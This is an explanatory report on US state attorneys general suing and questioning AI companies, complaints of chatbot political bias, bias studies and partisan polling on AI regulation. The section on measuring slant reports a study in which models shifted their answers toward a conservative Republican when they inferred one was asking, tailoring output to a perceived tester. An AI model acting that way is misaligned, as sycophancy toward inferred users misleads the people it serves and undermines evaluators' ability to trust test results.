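### Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings

Iowa began looking for outside lawyers long before it sued. On April 29, 2026, Attorney General Bird's office asked a state council for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The firm would work for a contingency fee, a share of what the state recovers, and would normally get nothing if the state lost. The office's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) argues that the case would raise new legal questions and require many depositions and experts. The office also asked to skip competitive bidding, which it called "not feasible".

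The request does not give the firm's percentage, which a separate agreement would set. The eight states share counsel, so the firm presumably also represents the other seven, possibly on different payment terms.

Other states have made similar arrangements. Bloomberg Law obtained contracts for *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* showing that one firm, Edelson, typically charges states 20 percent of the recovery. Florida hired the law firm Keller Postman for its suit against OpenAI, but the firm's announcement, *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, does not explain how the state is paying. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI also relies on an outside firm, which played a leading role in the opioid and social media cases.

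Both parties use these contracts. Mayes signed one for other consumer fraud cases in November 2025, and the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2025) labels it "Contingency Fee Only".

The case for contingency fees is that they let small offices sue large companies. Hilgers told Bloomberg Law that his entire staff would fit into a corner of one floor of a large firm. Taxpayers also avoid the cost of a losing case.

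A legislature that distrusts an attorney general can normally restrain the office by limiting its budget, but contingency fees let the office bring an expensive case without asking the legislature for money. Indiana's ban on such fees suggests that at least one legislature has recognized this problem.

The fees can also influence whom states sue. A private firm that gets paid from the winnings will prefer a rich defendant. It has little reason to pursue a bankrupt company or a small companion app, however dangerous. A defendant chosen for financial reasons could therefore appear to have been targeted for political ones.

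### Elections and the choice of OpenAI

The October suits came 20 days before a general election. The attorney general's office was on the ballot in six of the eight states: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska. The other two, Montana and West Virginia, elect their attorneys general in presidential years.

States with an attorney general election in November 2026 were barely overrepresented. They made up six of the eight, or 75 percent, compared with 30 of the 43 states that elect an attorney general, or 70 percent.

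Candidates for higher office were not overrepresented among the attorneys general who sued, either. The attorneys general of Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, Oklahoma and South Carolina all sought the governorship in 2026. All five signed the August 2025 letter but none sued, so if anything, ambitious officials chose the easier way to get publicity.

The timing is harder to dismiss. Iowa had been preparing its case for more than five months, so it did not invent the case for the campaign. But the states chose to file in mid-October when they could have filed in September or December. Oregon and California waited until two weeks after the election, although Bonta's office was on the ballot too. Republicans still lost the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas, and the Democrats who won will inherit the cases.

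The choice of which companies to sue may also reflect politics. The August 2025 letter went to a dozen companies, but states in the table have sued only one of them, OpenAI. Meta's internal documents prompted the letter, yet none of these suits is about Meta's chatbots. Nearly every state had its own claims against Meta over social media, which the company settled in August 2026.

OpenAI is also the obvious defendant for reasons unrelated to politics. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the lawsuits. Private plaintiffs, who are not seeking election, have filed dozens of suits against the company, and Bernard and Hendrix count five more in the same week as the states' suits. The private cases gave the states chat logs and other evidence that may not exist for smaller companies.

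The Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the states sued, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Anthropic also received the 2025 letter, so it has faced some scrutiny even though none of these states has sued it.

A list of cases can't show whether party politics affects enforcement, because investigations that were never opened leave no record. Suppose a Republican office received strong complaints about two chatbots and pursued only the one whose owner was unpopular with Republicans. The public would see a reasonable suit against one company and nothing about the other. The same would be true if a Democratic office spared a donor. Investigations that are opened can also end without a public announcement.

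Researchers would need to know how many complaints an office received about each company, how serious the complaints were and which ones led to investigative demands to detect this kind of favoritism. Public records requests might produce some of this information. Without it, the lack of a lawsuit against a company is very weak evidence that anyone protected that company.

### Republican officials and xAI

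xAI offers a partial test. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, so a Republican attorney general who chose targets for political reasons might have left his company alone. In January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent.

California's attorney general, a Democrat, acted first by opening an investigation. Nine days later, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it do more to stop the images. Illinois's attorney general described the group as bipartisan, and at least six of the signers must have been Republicans. Twenty-four Republicans had also signed the August 2025 letter, whose recipients included xAI. Republicans as a group therefore did not shield Musk's company from criticism.

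Republicans have treated xAI more gently than OpenAI. They have filed eight suits against OpenAI over harm to children, while their documented action against xAI consists of letters. But no Democrat in the table has sued xAI either, so loyalty to Musk can't be the whole explanation.

The law may explain part of the difference. In most of the Grok cases, the victim is the person in the image, who may never have used the product or read any promise about its safety. A deception claim suits that person less well than a parent who trusted OpenAI's age rating. The cases against OpenAI also involve deaths, and lawyers had already assembled much of the evidence.

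A list of the Republicans who signed the January letter would improve this test, because the total of 35 signers could include either six or 15 Republicans. Six out of 27 would suggest that most Republicans avoided confronting Musk, while 15 would suggest that party made little difference.

### How companies and officials responded

OpenAI defended its product without attacking the attorneys general. It said it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, but admitted that no system could be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. When the coalition of 42 began its investigation in June, the company said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

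OpenAI came closest to complaining of unfair treatment when it called for state policies that apply to the entire industry and "not just one company". It was objecting to being singled out, but it did not accuse anyone of a political motive. Platformer expects the company to argue instead in its legal defense that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, that the people who were harmed were already in crisis, and that the product has become safer.

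Character.AI changed its product before Kentucky sued, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The 40 attorneys general in the bankruptcy case answered that such measures were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. This is a good argument for continuing a case after a company has improved, regardless of who makes it.

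Bird announced the suits at the Iowa Capitol with Hilgers, McCuskey and Kris Kobach of Kansas, all Republicans. Kobach said that attorneys general do not usually gather to announce a lawsuit unless it is "really, really important", and that he had driven three and a half hours to be there. OpenAI did not publicly accuse the officials of seeking publicity. Kobach also said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, which had received more than 150 bills and had not voted on most of them even in committee. Opsahl (2026) reported his remarks in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

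In his answer, Kobach defended the publicity more than he denied wanting it, which is not damning in itself. But four Republicans on a stage three weeks before an election would look like a campaign event to some voters, and Mayes's absence did nothing to change that.

The officials also gave legal reasons for suing separately. Bird said each state could then rely on its own consumer protection law. Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury to decide what harm the state had suffered. A local jury could also help a state against a distant technology company. The drawback of filing separately is that, counting Florida's case, courts in nine states may now have to consider many of the same claims about the same product and could reach different answers.

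## Complaints that chatbots are politically biased

In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He acted alone, unlike the dozens of attorneys general who wrote to AI companies about children the following month. Bailey presented a political complaint as consumer fraud. Such a case can be made in principle, but it was hard to make with the evidence he had.

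### The Missouri demands

The evidence came from MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center. On June 23 its staff asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

In a letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's consumer protection statute. He argued that the companies present their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact but the chatbots give slanted answers, so Missourians are not getting what the companies advertise. But he did not quote any advertisement or statement in which Microsoft promised neutrality. He wrote that "we're supposed to believe" chatbots deliver facts free of bias, which is his own account of what the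 companies imply.

Bailey also suggested that the companies could lose their federal "safe harbor" if their chatbots gave slanted answers. He apparently meant Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The threat was muddled, because Section 230 does not require neutrality and may not cover text that a company's own chatbot writes.

He asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or demoting "any particular input in order to produce a deliberately curated response". The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating* points out that this could cover nearly everything a company has written about training, since training a model involves a lot of choosing and weighting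 inputs. He also wanted the records behind Trump's low ranking and the chatbots' treatment of the founding fathers. His office accused Gemini of "radical rhetoric" about the founders but gave no examples, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.

Despite these broad demands, the Microsoft letter asked only for "voluntary compliance". Bailey chose not to use a stronger tool, the civil investigative demand, on the chatbots. He had announced one twelve days before the date of the letter to find out whether Google and Meta were suppressing posts about firearms, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025).

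The Microsoft letter, which accused the company of getting its facts wrong, also contained a basic error in its main piece of evidence. Bailey wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had ranked Trump last, but the test he cited reported that Copilot refused to answer. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, correctly names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, but still accuses Copilot of giving a misleading answer.

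### Why Bailey left out xAI

Bailey did not write to xAI, the maker of Grok. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* hints at favoritism, since an official worried about antisemitism should have been interested in a chatbot that had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler".

Bailey may have had a more innocent reason for leaving out Grok, which had ranked Trump first and so had not done what he was complaining about. He also left out DeepSeek, which a Missouri Republican had no obvious reason to favor. But his legal theory was about false claims of neutrality, so his inquiry should have gone to all six companies. A company that sells a chatbot as neutral deceives customers just as much when the chatbot is biased toward Trump as when it is biased against him.

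Bailey's record also made it easy to suspect a political motive. ProPublica describes a 2024 letter in which he blamed a school district's diversity policies for a fight between students. The district disputed his facts, and his office took no further action. Peverill Squire, a political scientist at the University of Missouri, told ProPublica that once Bailey had won the 2024 election, "his audience was really Trump". But Bailey had promised voters this kind of conservative activism, and he won nearly as many votes in the state as Trump. He may have been both sincere and seeking attention.

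### After Bailey left

Bailey left in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI, and the governor appointed another Republican, Catherine Hanaway, to replace him. As a lawyer for a wind power project, Hanaway had called the office's investigation of her client "unlawful and politically motivated", according to KCUR (2025). She said she was more interested in Medicaid fraud, consumer protection and violent crime.

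The *2025 Year in Review* from the Missouri Attorney General's Office lists the firearms investigation of Google and Meta among the year's notable investigations, but not the chatbot letters. The office's *Missouri Attorney General Hanaway Marks 100 Days in Office* (2025) describes AI as a danger to children and as software for the office's lawyers. In October 2026, Hanaway demanded that TikTok explain how it promotes content to children and young adults, as reported in KOMU 8's *Missouri AG demands TikTok explain how content reaches young users* (2026).

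The office does not appear to have sued any of the four companies over the rankings, settled with them or published their answers. The companies may have replied privately, but the inquiry seems to have lapsed without a change of party in the office. Hanaway continued other investigations that Bailey had begun but dropped this one, or at least stopped talking about it.

### When political slant could be deception

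An attorney general would have a better case than Bailey's against a company that advertised its chatbot as politically neutral but secretly instructed it to describe one party's candidates more favorably. Customers who wanted a neutral product would not have received one. The attorney general could prove this by comparing the advertisement with the instructions, without deciding which party deserves the better description.

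Users may also depend on such a promise more than newspaper readers do. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that people treat AI as an adviser and can't easily see the assumptions behind an answer. Hall and colleagues estimated from a survey that one in five Americans were already asking ChatGPT about politics. Estimates of how many use AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project.

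Companies have since made the kind of promise that Bailey's letter lacked. In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company designs ChatGPT to be objective by default and that it should not favor either side (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). Musk has vowed to make Grok "politically neutral". But these statements partly describe the companies' aims. A company that aims for neutrality and falls short has not necessarily lied, so an attorney general would want evidence that it knew its claims were untrue.

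Rankings are a poor basis for a case like this. Bailey's office called the question about presidents "straightforward", citing Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem and his role in the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and Arab states. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked ChatGPT the same question, it cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal, according to JTA's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*. All of these things can be true, and the ranking depends on how much weight each one gets, which no fact would settle.

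The reasons for a ranking can still be bad. According to MRC Free Speech America, Meta AI ranked Joe Biden first even though it wrote that its search results contained "no direct information" on his stance. This is a fair criticism of the product, but the user had insisted on a ranking, and giving one based on little evidence falls well short of defrauding a customer.

Letting officials punish slanted answers would also give them power over political opinion. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Kazaryan and Haek, of The Future of Free Speech, note that Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for pressuring social media companies over what users could say.

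An official could get results without winning in court. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School pointed out to Platformer that demands for documents can turn up embarrassing emails, and that companies often prefer to appease officials. If a company responded by quietly making its chatbot more favorable to the president, the inquiry would have created the kind of bias it was meant to expose, and the public might never find out.

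### Measuring slant

Conservatives are right that most chatbots lean left on most tests. Hall and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. People saw a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

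When Hall's team repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, Republicans again saw the most slant, but Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted. Some Democrats therefore share the complaint, although most of the politicians who make it are Republicans.

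Other researchers have given chatbots surveys designed for people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 policy questions from a national survey of voters, and every model's answers placed it on the Democratic side. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 1,540 survey items. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of all items, and on 75 to 82 percent of the items that most divided the parties. But the answers shifted substantially when the prompt indicated that a conservative Republican was asking. Some of the measured slant may therefore reflect a model's inference about who is testing it.

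Conservative groups also cite a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. In the study, five chatbots, including Grok, rated 26 think tanks and gave higher marks to those on the left for qualities such as objectivity, according to MRC Free Speech America. Ratings like these can't show whether the chatbots are biased or the think tanks really differ in those qualities.

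The Washington Post ran its own test in 2026, limiting chatbots' answers to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90 percent, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Gemini's results show that the word limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, although it left little room for a second side. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

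Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92 percent of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

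Those percentages leave out refusals. According to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, GPT refused 313 of 1,437 times and Grok 375, so GPT named a Democrat in about 75 percent of all its responses and Grok a Republican in about 66 percent, which is still a large gap. However, Convovo tested the versions that software developers use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, although Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple prompts.

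A chatbot's measured political leaning depends heavily on the test, as Grok's results show. The table compares Grok's placement in five tests, which covered different versions of the model.

| Test | What the model had to do | Where Grok placed |
|---|---|---|
| Hall's ratings, May 2025 | Answer 30 contested questions | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Hall's ratings, late summer 2025 | Answer contested questions | Most left-leaning of the major models |
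| Voter survey, 2025 | Answer 46 policy questions as a voter | Most conservative on average, but still on the Democratic side |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answer in 30 words | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Name one candidate | Republican in 92 percent of its choices between the two parties |

An attorney general could use this table to accuse Musk's xAI of selling either a left-wing or a right-wing product. If measured slant were enough to prove a claim of neutrality false, xAI would be one of the easier targets.

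### What the measurements can establish about deception

The test closest to what customers receive found a much smaller effect, though it measured something narrower. Just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions in their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans). Turning memory on moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote.

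A state's case is harder to make because ChatGPT has no single answer to test. A Republican and a Democrat in Missouri could ask the same question and get answers that lean slightly in opposite directions. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, so neither user would have an obvious false statement to report.

Ratings by the public are more relevant to deception than survey scores, since consumer protection law considers how ordinary customers understand a product. But Hall's raters knew they were looking for slant. If ordinary users notice it less easily, they are more likely to be misled, and a promise of neutrality could do more harm. To find out whether they are misled, researchers would have to show people the company's claims, let them use the chatbot, and then ask what they believed about it.

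None of these tests can show what a company knew. An attorney general would need the company's internal tests, its instructions to the model and its advertising to show that, a much shorter list than Bailey's. Hall's team also found that simply telling models to be neutral produced answers that users saw as less slanted. A company that knew about a slant, had a simple way to reduce it and kept advertising neutrality would be in a weak position. Hall warns that neutrality is "not a panacea", since some questions have a factual answer that one party may dislike.

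### The federal order on "woke AI"

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and may have to pay for shutting the system down.

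The government has more freedom as a customer than Bailey had as an enforcer, because an agency can choose what to buy and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The exception for visible judgments is also sensible. It keeps the focus on hidden slant, the real problem in a deception case.

But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out and mentions no conservative equivalent. Hall also notes that the administration did not explain how to define or measure ideological bias. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of a model and the rules for its use. These documents make compliance easier to check but do not define what counts as bias.

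Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. Most chatbots have shown little sign of that so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found no significant change in response to politics in Washington, except in Grok. The Post's 2026 results likewise showed most models still leaning left nearly a year after the order.

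### Texas drops a viewpoint rule

Texas legislators considered a rule against viewpoint discrimination in 2025 but did not adopt it. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican representative, first proposed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination that resembled Colorado's. After businesses and conservative groups objected, he introduced a narrower bill, HB 149. An early version would have barred online platforms from intentionally using AI to ban or otherwise restrict users because of their political speech.

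The final law, in force since January 2026, does not contain that rule. It bans developing or using AI systems solely to violate a person's constitutional rights, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Legislators may have thought the viewpoint rule unnecessary because Texas already had a 2021 law against viewpoint discrimination by large social media platforms, though that law was still in litigation.

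Even the early version would not have helped Bailey, because it protected users' speech on a platform and his objection was to the output of the companies' own chatbots. Still, the Texas case fits the earlier expectation that some Republican legislators would hesitate to regulate political bias in private products, even where their party controls the state government.

The federal government has also used the deception argument against state laws. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state rules that make models alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deception. The order also criticized Colorado's discrimination law.

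### Other officials' complaints

Republicans in Congress have complained about political bias in AI and about political pressure on the companies that make it. In March 2025, Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. Four months later, Bailey was himself pushing companies to change what their chatbots said. Both men were responding to the belief that technology companies favor the left. Conservatives continue to voice that belief, and in a Fox News report, critics accuse chatbots of relying on left-wing media.

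Officials have had more success complaining about specific false statements. In August 2024, four Democratic secretaries of state and one Republican wrote to Musk because Grok had shown users false claims that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. His company then began directing people with election questions to a government voting website. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google that its Gemma model had generated a false accusation of sexual assault against her, and Google withdrew the model from its AI Studio website. Neither complaint required anyone to decide how highly a politician deserved to rank, and both companies acted without a lawsuit.

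## What polls show about party and AI regulation

Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to do more about AI, but the share is higher among Democrats. The size of the gap depends on the question. In a Pew Research Center poll from June 2025, Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI, as Anderson and Bishop reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Nine months later, the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI was 29 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

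Other national polls fall between those two. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes one by AP-NORC, the polling center of the Associated Press and the research group NORC. The table also uses *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, and reports by two polling firms, Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

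| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, 1,397 adults | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
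| Verasight, April 2026, 2,840 registered voters | Government should significantly regulate AI | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, same adults | "Very" concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
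| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, same adults | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 |

### Why the gaps differ

The size of the party gap depends partly on how strong a feeling the pollster counts. On Quinnipiac's question about concern, the gap is 21 points if only the "very concerned" are counted. Adding the "somewhat concerned" nearly halves it, because half of all Republicans chose the milder answer.

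Either the wording or the date of Pew's poll could explain why it found no gap between the parties. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so an alarmed Democrat and a mildly uneasy Republican could give the same answer. The poll is also the oldest in the table, and the parties may have moved apart since. From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

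The largest party gap comes from a question about whether the government is doing enough. To answer it, people have to judge the administration, which in March 2026 was Trump's, as well as the technology. Verasight instead asked how much regulation AI should have and found a gap of 11 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two polls differ in other ways, such as Verasight's use of registered voters.

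Part of the 29-point gap between the parties in Quinnipiac's poll also reflects uncertainty, since 18 percent of Republicans had no opinion on whether the government was doing enough, compared with 6 percent of Democrats. Among people who gave an opinion, about 94 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans said it wasn't doing enough, a gap of about 22 points.

The partisan gap can change from one question to the next within a single poll, so differences between samples can't fully explain why it varies. Democrats and Republicans in the Fox News poll differed by 6 points over protecting the public but split much more sharply over foreign policy. About six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

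### Correcting accounts of the Annenberg poll

Annenberg asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans answered "too little". Research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. concluded in the center's press release that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* went further, calling regulation the survey's "strongest point of agreement" and listing the same three percentages directly below.

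A majority of each party wanted more regulation, but the 24-point gap between them is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 7 points either way for a difference between the parties. The parties agreed more closely on other questions. For example, 56 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans expected AI to help medical research, according to the full results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

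Despite the 24-point gap, very few people in either party want less regulation. Only 7 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats said the government had done too much. The parties disagree about whether there is already enough regulation. Among Republicans, 39 percent thought the existing amount was about right, compared with 14 percent of Democrats.

The figure for independents deserves more caution than it has received, because it came from just 115 people and has a margin of error of about 11 points. In an August update with the same title, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) grouped people who had not named a party with the independents, and the independents' share in the same spring poll fell from 72 to 61 percent. The center repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 adults, most of whom had answered before, and 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans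 said "too little". That 22-point gap is too close to the earlier 24 points to show any change.

### Which harms divide the public

Annenberg's summer poll also asked what effect AI would have on six areas of life over the next ten years. The parties disagreed most about the environment, where 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to do harm. For jobs, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected harm.

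Children's safety online was less divisive. AI will make it worse, according to 66 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans. The gap on privacy was also 9 points. Child safety therefore looks like a worry that both parties share, among the public as well as among legislators and attorneys general, though Democrats are probably somewhat more worried.

Annenberg asked about 13 areas in its two 2026 polls, but not about discrimination by algorithms or political bias in chatbots. The area closest to political bias was the accuracy of online news and information, which 57 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm. Among officials, complaints about slanted chatbots come mostly from Republicans, so one might have expected the reverse. But people who worry about accuracy could easily have been thinking of fake videos.

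In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call it very important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental damage, and Republicans on competing with other countries (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Republicans and Democrats differed more on military AI than on any question in the table. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats supported letting the military use AI to select targets. State legislators divided in much the same way over autonomous weapons in 2021.

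### Support for specific safeguards

In a Quinnipiac poll, Democrats and Republicans differed more over how strictly to regulate AI-generated images and audio in political ads than over whether to regulate them. Forty-five percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans chose a total ban, while 41 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans preferred to require disclosure. In total, 86 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans favored some rule. Legislators likewise mostly agreed that AI needed attention but differed over how strict to be.

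Broad safety requirements are very popular. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, 86 percent of adults said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this. In the same poll, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, 89 percent wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

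Even with totals this high, the gap between the parties could be large. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported the standards. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, support among Republicans would be only 53 percent. The real gap is probably much smaller, but the total alone can't rule out this extreme case.

Advocacy groups have commissioned some of the polls on safeguards, and they can choose questions that suit their case and publicize the answers they like. One such group, the AI Policy Institute in Washington, paid for a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported a "formal review process" before companies could release the most advanced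 models widely. The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is close to the one Verasight found over significant regulation, so there is no particular reason to distrust it.

Some of these questions give a role to the federal government, but none mentions state attorneys general. They also don't cover whether injured families can sue or must rely on the attorney general, which is the main difference between Republican and Democratic chatbot laws.

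### Washington or the states

Few people want state governments to take the lead on AI, regardless of party. In Annenberg's spring poll, 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans thought the states should lead, while 57 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans chose the federal government. A third of all adults weren't sure.

States rank higher when pollsters offer more choices. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. Of these, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Congress and the president together drew 35 percent, but listing them separately made the states look like a leading choice.

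In a May 2026 Fox News poll, voters could assign responsibility to more than one body. Fifty-four percent said the technology industry should have a "great deal" of responsibility, 51 percent said the federal government should, and 39 percent said state governments should.

Voters may want Washington to lead on AI regulation without wanting to stop the states from acting. In another poll by the AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group, half of voters would let states act until Congress passed federal rules, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Support for barring them was highest among Republicans, at 20 percent, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. So although Trump's administration has tried to restrict state AI laws, few of his party's voters want a complete ban on them.

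A different advocacy group, Demand Progress (2025), told Democrats that a federal ban on state AI rules was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress" before asking them about it. Their answers might show how Democrats would react during a campaign, but they are a poor measure of what Democrats think about state regulation, because many would oppose almost any bill introduced that way.

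### Does trust follow the party in the White House?

Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI, but they differ in how much they trust the people who would regulate it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. According to Anderson and Bishop, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats did. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54 percent) than the United States.

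A repeated Pew question about confidence in the government gives the best evidence on whether trust depends on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that by February 2026, under Trump, Democrats had become the more skeptical party, with 74 percent expressing little or no confidence, compared with 61 percent of Republicans.

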